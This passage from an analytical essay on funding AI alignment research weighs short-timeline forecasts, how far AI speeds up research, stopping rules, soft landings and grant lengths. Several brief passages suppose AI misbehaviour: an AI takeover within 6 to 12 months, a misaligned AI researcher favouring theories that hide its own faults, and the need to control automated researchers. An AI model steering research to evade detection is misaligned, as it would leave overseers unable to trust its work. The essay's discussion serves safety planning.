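The calculation also treats all successes as equally valuable. If a success with the radical approach were worth twice as much as a routine one, trying it would be the better choice even with only one period left (0.3 × 2 = 0.6, compared with 0.5). A short deadline is therefore a stronger argument against exploration that would bring steady improvement than against trying something that is unlikely to work but would be much better if it did.

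### What do forecasters expect?

Many forecasters changed their minds in November 2026 because of an 11-week METR study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

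The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

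The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took the study very seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods produced dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several of those methods start from METR's findings or Anthropic's own figures, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

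The group's forecasts have also been unstable. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved one member's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. At that time Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later, the whole group thought 2027 likely.

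Other forecasts vary more. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if nobody slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it by 2030 and that many people remain sceptical of such dates. Christiano, ARC's leader, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

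A funder should take the short forecasts seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Experts had mostly expected too little, and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, had done worse. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

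The table shows how many complete research periods fit before each date, starting in December 2026. The radical approach needs four.

| Forecast | Two-year periods | Half-year periods |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | 0 | 2 |
| Superintelligence in early 2028 (Jurkovic) | 0 | 2 |
| Superintelligence by the start of 2030 (Patel) | 1 | 6 |
| Neither before the end of 2034 | 4 | 16 |

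At the usual pace of research, none of the three forecasts leaves enough time. With a fourfold speed-up, only Patel's does.

### The case for impatience

If the shorter forecasts are right, most of a seven-year grant would pay for research that came too late to use. The same money could support work that helps with the next models, such as better monitoring. Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar choice when it shifted towards work aimed at results within 18 months.

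Jurkovic wants people to favour work that could be useful within 6 to 12 months. He recommends that technical researchers outside the AI companies measure AI progress and companies' use of computing power, to make a pause practical, and investigate incidents, so that more people would see the need for a pause. He also wants some people to work on aligning and controlling the first automated researchers. That work would also help slower agendas, because a funder that hopes AI will complete them needs automated researchers it can trust.

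However, quick work may not be enough. Lifland (2026) doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, his response to a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower AI development. If he is right, the short-term work can succeed only by buying time for the harder research, which someone would still need to do.

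### Why uncertain timelines leave room for slow research

The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a funder has to estimate for itself how likely one is. A small slowdown would barely help a slow agenda. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because companies could keep working with their previous model, which would be only slightly worse. That is less than one of the half-year periods in the calculation above. The many years that Lifland wants would add several periods even at the usual pace of research.

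Exploring can be the right choice even if there is probably too little time for it. In the calculation, each extra period adds the same amount to its advantage, so the choice depends on the average number of periods left. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one period remains after the first, and a 40% chance that five do. The average is 2.6, more than the 2.2 needed, so exploring is worthwhile even though playing safe would turn out better 60% of the time.

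The answer can change if success matters more on one timeline than on the other. With one period left, exploring loses 0.11 of a success, and with five left it gains 0.25. If a success is worth twice as much when time is short, the average result becomes

0.6 × 2 × (−0.11) + 0.4 × 0.25 = −0.03

and the funder should play safe. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends weighing both things, the probability of each timeline and how much good a given strategy could do if it came true. Short timelines may deserve extra weight because they are more dangerous and fewer people are ready for them. But on a longer timeline, a grant made now has years in which to train people and produce results that others can use.

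A funder with many grants can support work suited to both short and long timelines. The tenth team monitoring next year's models probably adds less than the first, so at some point the next grant would do more good in slow research, even if the funder thinks short timelines are more likely.

### Could AI researchers finish what people begin?

Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that an agenda may be worth pursuing even if people would need decades to make it practical, because they could direct AI to continue it once AI can do research. Without such an agenda, they would have to rely more on AI's own judgement about what to study. Understanding the work better would also help people direct AI towards the useful parts. Nesov thought this argument mattered most for agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability might be useful soon anyway.

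If Nesov is right, people only need to get far enough for someone else to take over, which is much less than finishing a theory. Two years of work could be worthwhile if it produced clear definitions, a precise conjecture and a record of what had failed. ARC's sampling standard, which outsiders can already compete to meet, is a good example of something to hand over.

One commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, agreed that a half-finished paper would be better than nothing but guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. Such research takes time away from work on existing systems and policy, and if the theory is wrong, it could mislead AI researchers. Theorists also have an obvious motive to believe an argument for continuing as before.

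Even a tenfold loss on short timelines may leave much of an agenda's value, because timelines may be longer. If the chance of a short timeline is *p*, the agenda keeps 1 − 0.9*p* of its original value, assuming success matters equally on short and long timelines. That is 55% if *p* is 50% and 28% if *p* is 80%. In both cases, an agenda that was barely worth its cost would no longer deserve funding, but one that was worth four times its cost still would.

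Jurkovic raised a different problem in his reply to Nesov. Someone has to decide that AI researchers should continue the agenda, and the leaders of AI companies are unlikely to choose one they don't respect. He concluded that theorists should work on their credibility, and leave projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier. Wentworth answered that outsiders could continue their own agendas with publicly available models. But another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought companies might stop releasing their best models. If progress accelerated, models only 90 days behind the best could be far less capable.

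Finishing an agenda sooner also doesn't help if dangerous AI arrives before it's done, as Lucas Teixeira pointed out in the same discussion. Suppose that, at the usual pace, dangerous AI is eight years away and an alignment agenda takes eight years to finish. If AI makes both AI development and alignment research four times faster, dangerous AI arrives in two years, and researchers still finish the agenda in time. If alignment research only doubles its pace, they finish only half of it by then.

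AI might speed up alignment theory more than AI development, because theory needs little computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers that if AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work far more. Larger training runs account for part of that progress, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times faster. Improving them takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. It has to speed up further as the easy improvements run out, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times. Anthropic's staff estimate about 12 times.

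A theorist who got the same help would not have to wait for large experiments. But much of METR's evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, and a large part of alignment theory is formulating the problem.

### Can AI judge a theory as well as it checks a proof?

AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science are good evidence for Nesov's view. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version that a computer can check (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which had been an open problem for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted them on his blog as writing that the main ideas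 were "entirely generated by AI". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

So AI can come up with ideas as well as check the details. In both cases, though, people had already stated the problem precisely, and experts could recognise a solution when they saw one.

The evidence on whether AI is speeding up research in general is mixed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research in October. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the following month the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities.

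Both statements could be true if AI does much of the work but slower steps still determine the overall pace. The October assessment is better evidence of that pace than an executive's interview, which is not a measurement. But the assessment covers only one company, and METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested something closer to open-ended research by asking AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, even though the agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test used only one human invention, so it is weak evidence of how agents would do on others. But the agents had a measurable score to improve, which theorists often don't.

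A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real AI system or that the theorem would make one safer. For example, a computer could check Wentworth's theorem about natural latents, but someone would still have to find out whether a model's concept of honesty meets the theorem's conditions. ARC's work on latent knowledge is harder to automate because it still lacks a precise conjecture.

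This limits how much AI can speed up a theoretical agenda. Suppose researchers spend half their time proving results and half deciding what to prove. If AI made the first half ten times faster and left the second unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times faster (1 / 0.55). The four periods in the calculation above would take 4.4 years instead of two. Even if AI could prove results instantly, the work would go four times faster only if researchers now spend no more than a quarter of their time deciding what to prove.

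Producing more theories doesn't solve the problem of judging them. Suppose AI researchers propose 100 theories, five of them sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the rest. About 24 pass, but only 19% of those are sound. If AI produced ten times as many theories of the same quality, reviewers would have ten times as much to read, and still only 19% of those they accepted would be sound.

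One of Nesov's commenters observed that people should probably trust AI systems doing research less than human researchers, which makes AI less suitable for work that is hard to explain or judge. A misaligned system might favour a theory that lets its own faults go undetected. Proof checking guards well against false proofs, but a human, or an AI system that people had good reason to trust, would still need to review the choice of definitions.

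### Does urgency change which research is worth pursuing?

Philosophers of science distinguish accepting a theory (treating it as true) from pursuing it (working on it because it might prove fruitful). A theory can be worth pursuing long before anyone should accept it. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, reviews the debate about how to recognise such theories, including a dispute about whether deadlines matter.

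The philosopher Jamie Shaw thinks short timelines weaken the case for patient funding. He separates urgent science, which has a deadline because of a practical or moral need, from what he calls luxury science, which has none. Developing a vaccine during a pandemic is urgent, while testing for Hawking radiation, a predicted glow from black holes, is a luxury. Shaw cites studies suggesting that reviewers can predict success somewhat over less than five years, but not over longer periods. He concludes that funders have reasons to prefer some urgent projects to others, but should treat all luxury projects as equally promising.

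Alignment theory doesn't fit easily into either category. It serves a practical need and may have a deadline, but much of it is as unpredictable as basic physics. A 2028 deadline would make a ten-year agenda less useful, but it wouldn't make the agenda easier to judge.

Fischer replies that basic research has deadlines too. If it goes too long without results, people leave, and a discovery that seemed delayed may never happen. Particle physicists worry about this because a long gap after the Large Hadron Collider would leave young researchers without an experiment to train on. Alignment agendas are more fragile, since some depend on two or three people. If a funder dropped one of these in a rush for quick results, there might be nobody left who could explain it to an AI researcher.

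Fischer also thinks predictability depends less on the deadline than on how clearly people can state what they need. A team can plan how to detect a particular kind of lie in a model's answers much more easily than it can plan how to develop a theory of agency.

Researchers' abilities matter too. Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa, whom Fischer discusses, argue that an urgent question obliges scientists to work on it only if they are able to, and that other considerations can override this obligation. So a funder could consider next year's models the most urgent problem and still pay a mathematician to continue with theory, if the mathematician would add little to work on those models. Charbel-Raphaël's objection about lost hours is much stronger when the theorist is also a good engineer.

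One way to compare projects is to subtract the cost of pursuing each one from its expected gain in knowledge. Fischer traces this method to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and warns that it is usually impossible to put exact numbers on it. For an alignment funder, the gain also depends on whether the result arrives in time.

Suppose an eight-year theory project would be worth 100 if finished, a one-year project would be worth 40, and each costs 20. Without a deadline, the theory project is better, with a net value of 80 compared with 20. Now suppose there is a 25% chance of having eight years and a 90% chance of having one. If unfinished work is worth nothing, the one-year project is better, with an expected net value of 16 (0.90 × 40 − 20) compared with 5 (0.25 × 100 − 20) for the theory project.

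But if AI researchers could use the unfinished theory, and it kept 30% of its value, the theory project would be worth 27.5 (25 + 0.75 × 30 − 20) and would again beat the short project. The unfinished theory needs to keep only about 15% of its value for the two projects to be equal. Charbel-Raphaël's guess of a tenfold loss would leave it with 10%, just short of that, while a funder who shares Nesov's confidence in AI researchers would expect it to keep well over 15%.

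## How can an alignment funder stop projects without punishing exploration?

An alignment funder can stop a project and keep supporting the researcher by paying for a new project or a few months of transition. Current alignment grants offer little such support. Most last two years or less, and two British funders can end a grant within months of its start. But a funder should limit how much protection it offers, because a large enough payment after failure will attract people who expect to fail.

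### Alignment grants in 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made more than $150 million in technical AI safety grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for aspiring grantmakers. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered $50,000 to $5 million for projects expected to take six months to two years. It welcomed entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence but set a high bar for them, and advised applicants who had a choice of topics to pick another.

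Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, usually offered first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The funder then considered renewing a grant once there was more evidence of success, and it might add money before the grant ended if success was clear early. In Manso's model, rewarding early success in this way can push researchers towards low-risk work.

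Established organisations could also apply for general support, which they could spend as they liked. However, Coefficient Giving expected applicants' plans to stay close to their past successes and told organisations with very different plans to apply for a project grant, so the most flexible funding went to those that planned the least change.

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, or about £450,000 each on average. AISI's *The Alignment Project* adds that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if AISI pays directly. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on milestones.

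The table compares the standard agreement for DSIT-funded projects with ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024). DSIT is the government department to which AISI belongs. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government funder of speculative research. Other funders in the Alignment Project may use different terms.

| | Alignment Project, DSIT-funded | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
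| Review of the grant | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Change of research plan by the grantee | Not allowed | Needs ARIA's written agreement |
| Researcher moves to another institution | Agreement ends | Grant can move too, if ARIA and both institutions agree |
| Notice to end the grant without a breach | 30 working days | 60 days |

Both funders can respond to a poor review by cutting the grant, demanding improvements or ending the agreement. The formal review horizon is therefore one month for DSIT and three months for ARIA. Having these legal powers doesn't show how often either funder uses them. NIH had similar powers for decades and hardly ever ended a grant midway. But a researcher deciding whether to try something risky has to consider what the funder could do. Capecchi would have needed ARIA's permission to concentrate on gene targeting, and DSIT's terms would have ruled it out.

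A funder may also stop work that has not failed. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop machine learning tools for its programme on AI with verifiable safety guarantees. It first paid up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains. Shortly before applications for the main award closed in 2025, the programme's leader concluded that ARIA would probably choose nobody, because AI models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. A colleague then suggested stopping the competition immediately (ARIA, 2025), and ARIA cancelled it and moved its effort to another part of the programme. A funder that stops work for this reason should say so publicly, so that other funders don't count the decision against the researchers.

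### Ending the project and keeping the researcher

Researchers whose jobs depend on a single project may stay with it partly because they fear they won't find anything else, as Matolcsi did at ARC. A funder can remove that fear by guaranteeing the researcher's salary for a fixed period and reviewing only the project. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers already have this kind of security as employees.

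If a funder stops a project but keeps paying the researcher's salary, it saves only the project's other expenses. Suppose a three-year grant pays $150,000 a year in salary and $350,000 a year for computing and assistants. Stopping the project after one year saves $700,000 of the remaining $1 million. For a theorist with the same salary and $10,000 a year in expenses, it saves $20,000 of the remaining $320,000. Stopping a theoretical project mainly frees the researcher's time, so guaranteeing the salary is worthwhile only if that researcher's next idea is likely to be at least as good as a new applicant's.

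A researcher could abuse the arrangement by renaming the old project, or by changing subject whenever a difficult test approaches. The funder can limit the number of fresh starts and ask for a written account of what went wrong before paying for the next one. Other researchers could use these accounts too.

### A first review that can only advise

Researchers have little reason to tell reviewers about a problem if the reviewers can end their funding. Making the first review purely advisory makes it safer to be honest.

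The Alignment Project partly separates advice from judgement. AISI assigns each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert who helps improve the proposal but does not sit on the panel that assesses it. After the award, AISI's monitoring typically includes monthly calls with the sponsor, and AISI may tie payments to this monitoring. A grantee who admits to the sponsor that a project is in trouble is therefore telling the funder, and would probably say more to an adviser who reported nothing to the funder.

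The drawback is that the funder can no longer abandon projects at the first review. Suppose it supports ten researchers at $200,000 a year each, and after a year the advisers think three of the projects are hopeless. If all three researchers carry on, the funder spends another $600,000 on those projects before the next review. If two take the advice and switch to something better, only $200,000 goes to a project the advisers think is hopeless. Some researchers will ignore the advice because there is no penalty for doing so, and some of them will be right. Funders can also cheat by using the supposedly private advice when they decide on renewal. To prevent this, different people should conduct the two reviews.

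### What would a soft landing cost?

The expected cost of a soft landing is

chance of being stopped × length of the landing × annual cost

For a two-year grant at $200,000 a year, a six-month phase-out costs $100,000 if the researcher needs it. If the funder stops half its grantees, this adds an average of $50,000, or 12.5%, to each $400,000 grant. If it stops 80% of them, this adds 20%. HHMI can afford a two-year phase-out partly because most of its investigators pass their reviews. A funder that stops many projects early would need a shorter one.

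Existing alignment grants only partly protect researchers whose projects are stopped. When ARIA ends a grant on 60 days' notice, it also pays costs that the grantee cannot avoid, up to the grant's maximum. That protects the institution from unpaid bills more than it helps the researcher find another job. If a grantee cannot complete an Alignment Project grant, the funders may ask for part of the money back unless the grantee has a valid reason. They could reassure researchers at almost no cost by stating in the agreement that a failed hypothesis is a valid reason.

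Some people might stop working once they know they will receive transition pay when their project ends. The funder can require evidence of serious work, such as code, failed proofs or laboratory notes, before it pays. It can also pay a lump sum, so that nobody loses money by finding a new job quickly.

### Stopping rules that the researcher writes

Researchers often know better than their funders which result should end a project. A funder can ask them to write down that result and a deadline before they start. A theorist might agree to stop if the simplest case is still unproved after 18 months. This also protects the theorist, because a first year without results is then no reason to stop. Agreeing on the rule in advance also helps avoid disputes like the one between MIRI and Open Philanthropy over what poor reviews meant.

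Good stopping rules are hard to write for exploratory work like Lindsey's project on the character of chatbots, which had no measurable task at first. A funder could let researchers wait a few months before writing the rule, or revise it once, as long as they do so before seeing the result that would trigger it.

The most obvious way to abuse a stopping rule is to set a test that nearly any project would pass. Suppose 20% of projects are good and 90% of the good ones pass. If 80% of the bad ones also pass, a project that passes has a 22% chance of being good, so the funder has learned almost nothing. If only 30% of the bad ones pass, the chance is 43%. The funder should ask an outside expert how likely a bad project would be to pass, and reject the rule if that probability is too high.

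The funder and the researchers also need a way to set the stopping rule aside. A rule written for ARIA's machine learning competition in 2024 probably wouldn't have included the reason the competition ended.

### When does paying for failure attract weak candidates?

In two models published after Manso's, paying after failure has a different purpose, which is to deal with candidates who know more about their own prospects than the employer does.

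*Learning from Failures* (Khalil, Lawarree and Rodivilov, 2020) considers an employer who hires someone to investigate a project and then carry it out. The investigation may reveal that the project will be expensive, and the contract fixes in advance how long the investigation can last. Some investigators are better than others at discovering high costs, but the employer can't tell which. The employer may have to pay weaker investigators extra so that they don't pretend to be better. Better investigators may then pretend to be weaker to get the extra pay. To discourage this, the employer should make the extra pay depend on an outcome that weaker investigators are more likely to have.

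In one of the paper's illustrations, costs have a 70% chance of being high. If they are, a good investigator has a 35% chance of finding out in each period, and a weak one has a 20% chance. The table compares two outcomes for which the employer could pay the weak investigator.

| Length of investigation | No discovery: weak, good, ratio | Discovery in the last period: weak, good, ratio |
|---|---|---|
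| Five periods | 53%, 38%, 1.39 | 5.7%, 4.4%, 1.31 |
| Six periods | 48%, 35%, 1.37 | 4.6%, 2.8%, 1.61 |

With five periods, finding nothing is the better sign of a weak investigator, so the payment should follow failure. With six, a late success is the better sign, because a good investigator would probably have succeeded sooner, so the payment should follow late success. Khalil and colleagues find that this pattern holds generally. They expect employers to tolerate failure more where experiments are expensive, as in oil drilling, than where they are cheap, as in online advertising.

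The second model, from *Rewarding success and failure* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov, 2024), adds the possibility of shirking. Here the candidates know how promising the project is, and the investigation looks for good news. If the investigation is likely to find any good news that exists, candidates with promising projects seldom fail, so a payment for failure goes mostly to candidates with less promising ones. But anyone can fail by doing nothing, so the employer must also raise the reward for success in every period, and success always pays more than failure. If experiments are costly and often miss good news, the best contract pays only for success.

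In both models, the employer carries out the project even after a failed investigation, so it can use weaker candidates. A research funder with far more applicants than grants would prefer that weaker candidates not apply.

Suppose a successful first grant leads to a second one worth 100 to the researcher. Strong candidates succeed 40% of the time and would give up other work worth 45 to take the first grant. Weak candidates succeed 10% of the time and would give up work worth 25. Without a soft landing, the first grant is worth 40 on average to strong candidates and 10 to weak ones, so neither group applies. The table shows what happens if the funder adds a soft landing.

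| Value of the landing to the researcher | Grant's value to strong candidates | Grant's value to weak candidates | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | Nobody |
| 12 | 47 | 21 | Strong candidates |
| 20 | 52 | 28 | Both |

A landing worth between about 8 and 17 attracts only the strong candidates. But if the weak candidates would give up work worth only 15, they would apply for any landing worth more than about 6, so any landing large enough to attract the strong candidates would attract the weak ones too. The funder would then do better to raise the reward for success. If a second grant were worth 115, the strong candidates would value the first grant at 46 and apply, while the weak ones would value it at only 11.5 and stay away.

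Candidates' alternatives also affect whether they want a long guarantee. *Experimentation and Project Selection* (Gomes, Gottlieb and Maestri, 2016) studies an investor who can judge an entrepreneur's project but doesn't know what else the entrepreneur could do. The investor's best offer is a choice of plans. Each guarantees funding until a certain date regardless of results, and continues it after that only if there has been at least one success. The better an entrepreneur's alternatives, the shorter the guarantee they choose.

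An alignment funder that offered only five-year guarantees might therefore attract many people with no other options. Some would be weak researchers, but others would be good theorists in a field with few jobs, so the funder should not treat a preference for a long grant as a bad sign. It could let applicants choose between a long guarantee and a shorter one with a larger follow-on grant if they succeed. Gomes and colleagues find a similar pattern when entrepreneurs also know more about their projects than the investor does. The more confident entrepreneurs accept a smaller fixed payment in return for a larger share of the revenue.

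### Ten researchers for two years or four for five?

A funder with $4 million can pay for 20 researcher-years at $200,000 each. It could support ten researchers for two years or four for five. Assume that:

- 20% of research agendas are good, and the funder cannot tell which from the proposals;
- a good agenda without a result has a 25% chance of producing one in each year of work, and a bad agenda never produces one;
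- only the first result from each agenda counts.

Ten two-year grants then produce more results on average than four five-year grants:

10 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.75²) = 0.88

4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.75⁵) = 0.61

Now suppose nobody can produce a result in the first year, because researchers need that time to learn a method or work out a precise question. Each grant has one productive year fewer:

10 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.50

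4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.75⁴) = 0.55

The five-year grants are now slightly better because the preparation year uses up half of a two-year grant but only a fifth of a five-year one. With 18 months of preparation, the long grants would produce almost twice as many results as the short ones.

Changing the share of good agendas would not change which schedule does better, since it affects both equally. The long grants could do better if the funder can identify the best applicants, because the four it chooses should then be better on average than the ten. Without a preparation year, this would require at least 29% of the four agendas to be good, compared with 20% of the ten.

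Short timelines favour the two-year grants. Even with a year of preparation, they would be the better choice if more than about 14% of the results from years three to five came too late to use.

The funder could also combine the two schedules. It could support six researchers for two years, then fund two who have no result yet for three more years and give the other four a six-month soft landing. This takes the same 20 researcher-years (12 + 6 + 2).

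| Schedule | Results without preparation | Results with a year of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten researchers for two years | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Four researchers for five years | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Combined, review no better than chance | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Combined, perfect review | 0.90 | 0.79 |

With a year of preparation, the combined schedule beats the other two even if its review is only modestly informative. If the funder chose at random which agendas to continue, each would have a 16% chance of being good, and the review has to raise that to about 21%. Without preparation, the combined schedule barely beats ten short grants even if its review is perfect.

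The soft landings use two researcher-years, enough to start a seventh researcher. By the same calculation, leaving them out would add 0.05 to 0.12 results with a year of preparation, depending on the quality of the review. But this assumes researchers would propose the same agendas without a landing. If at least 9–14% of them would instead choose safe work that could never produce a breakthrough, the landings are worth keeping.
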